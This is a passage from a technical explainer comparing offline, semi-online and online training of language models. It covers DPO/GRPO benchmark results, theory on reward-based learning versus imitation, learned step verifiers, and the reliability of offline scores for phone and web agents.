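| DPO, new writer every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline training achieved a little over half the improvement of online training. Replacing the model that generates the responses every 100 updates was enough to achieve the rest. The differences among the semi-online and online methods on this test are within the noise. For general requests, an interval of 100 updates made training unstable, but shorter intervals worked about as well as fully online training on AlpacaEval.

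The same scorer was available in every version, so the benefit came from scoring answers that the improved model would write. The starting model rarely writes those answers, so offline data cover them poorly. But online training can also narrow what the model tries. In the maths runs, the model's choice of next token became much less varied during training, which makes it less likely to find a different kind of solution.

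Training that improves a model by one reward can make it worse by another. Online training on general requests alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. Training on general requests and maths problems together gave 57.3 percent on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. A claim of improvement therefore has to specify the tasks and the scorer. The reward model in these experiments also favoured long answers, so Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

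### Scored attempts and correct examples

Another offline approach trains the model to copy correct solutions without using rewards. Setlur and colleagues compare it with training on the model's own attempts, scored by a checker. In their theory, the model gets no reward until it reaches the correct solution, then a reward of 1 for each token left in its budget of H tokens, so shorter solutions get a higher total reward.

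With n examples, copying can fall short by on the order of H/√n, while a simple method that uses rewards falls short by at most about H/n. For H = n = 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 tokens and 1 token, ignoring constants. The difference arises when the original model's solutions vary widely in length and style, because a copier has to imitate all of that variety while a learner with rewards can favour the quicker solutions. The result also requires the original model to have a reasonable chance of writing a better-than-average solution, which is a form of coverage.

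In this theory, the original model generates all the scored attempts, so they could come from a fixed log. The advantage comes from having scores, including scores for failures, and doesn't require online interaction.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows that interaction does matter in a setting where the goal is learning to check reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before their final answer. A verifier reads the problem and the steps so far and decides whether the latest step is valid. It makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct one.

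Accepting a wrong step, a soundness mistake, is usually worse than rejecting a correct one because later steps build on the error. But avoiding soundness mistakes completely can lead to many more mistakes overall. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate verifiers is always right, and an expert corrects the learner after each mistake. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most nine mistakes. One that must never accept a wrong step may reject 999 correct steps in the worst case. Allowing a single soundness mistake reduces the worst case to at most 44 mistakes.

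A learned verifier can make a weak model much more reliable. If each step has a 50 percent chance of being correct, the model completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. With a verifier, it can keep proposing each step until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier makes no mistakes, twelve tries per step are enough to keep the chance of running out of tries at any step below 5 percent. If none of the proposals for a step pass, the system answers "I don't know".

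Balcan and colleagues prove separate limits on the two kinds of error for new problems from the same source. Let M_s and M_c be the most soundness and completeness mistakes the verifier can make during learning. With high probability over the training, the system gives a wrong solution to at most a share

ε·M_s/(M_s + M_c)

of new problems. The corresponding limit for completeness mistakes has M_c in the numerator. With ε = 0.1, M_s = 1 and M_c = 44, the limits are 0.2 percent and 9.8 percent. The system may also abstain on problems where the model has little chance of finding a correct next step. The guarantee therefore supports a minimum value, but it shows near-optimality only if such problems are rare.

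Demonstrations by a perfect verifier can't give the same guarantee in general. In the counterexample, the model usually proposes ordinary steps, but if the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the model starts proposing one particular wrong step half the time. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so its records almost never contain that wrong step. If a learner trained on those records rejects most steps it has never seen, it rejects many correct ones. If it accepts most of them, it will probably accept the wrong step when the model proposes it after a mistaken rejection. An interactive learner makes that mistaken rejection during training, sees what follows and gets a correction.

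With m records and a class of verifiers of VC dimension d, the offline learner must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or accept wrong ones at a rate of at least about d/m. The interactive learner accepts wrong steps at a rate of about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. The constant in the offline bound is about 0.006, so the proof establishes a gap between the two learners only if d is at least in the hundreds.

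Offline data can remove the need for an expert during training if they include every correct solution to each training problem, because a program can then check any proposed step against those solutions. The verifier still has to train on new proposals from the model, but the program can label them.

### When an offline score marks valid actions wrong

*GUI-Libra* trains agents to operate phones and websites. The training is offline and matches the agents' actions to recorded demonstrations, which rarely show every correct action. For example, a user could open an app by tapping its icon or searching for its name. If the demonstration shows a tap, searching counts as wrong even though it works.

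*GUI-Libra* calls the reward for matching a recorded action partially verifiable. A match shows that the agent's action is valid, but a mismatch does not show whether it is valid or invalid. An agent that always chose valid alternatives to the recorded actions could complete every task and still have an offline score of zero. Matches are also reliable only if the records are correct. The researchers had to fix errors in about 20 percent of the actions in one of the original test sets.

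Let M be the offline score, the average probability that the agent chooses the recorded action. Let η be the average probability that it chooses a different valid action, and C the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a situation and how often the records contain it. If every failed task includes at least one invalid action, and the records contain every situation the agent reaches, then over H steps

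live success rate ≥ 1 − H·C·(1 − M − η).

With H = 10, M = 0.90, η = 0.08 and C = 1, its most favourable value, the agent succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. But the records don't show η, and if the analyst assumes η = 0 to be safe, the same offline score guarantees nothing. The real guarantee is weaker still because, in the theory, the situation includes the history of earlier actions, which makes C at least 10 when every task lasts ten steps.

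The offline score can still help rank agents if C and η are similar for all of them. A KL penalty encourages this by keeping the agent close to the model that first learned from the demonstrations. Across saved versions of two models, the correlation between offline score and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without. The reported p-values imply only about 14 versions in each group, so the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. Live success was also higher with a small penalty. For the smaller model, it was 25.2 percent with the penalty and 21.7 percent without.

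### Where the theory fits language models

Text generation is simpler than medicine in that each token changes the state in a known way, and the learner can restart from any partial answer any number of times. But an agent on a live website can't always predict how a page will respond or undo a purchase.

Developers know the exact probability with which an earlier model wrote each logged answer, so they don't have to estimate the behaviour policy for importance weighting. Long answers are still a problem, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If a new model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1 percent more likely, the answer's weight is about 21,000.

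When every possible text is a state, bounds that grow with the number of states are too large to be useful, and nobody has shown that language models satisfy the assumptions of a linear Markov decision process. The argument from identical logs requires neither a small number of states nor those assumptions, so it still applies to answers that nobody has scored.

Open-ended requests may have no single reward function to estimate. DPO and most reward models assume that each answer has a score and that people tend to prefer the answer with the higher score. Suppose three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, so a policy that is optimal for the fitted scores may give an answer when most people prefer another.
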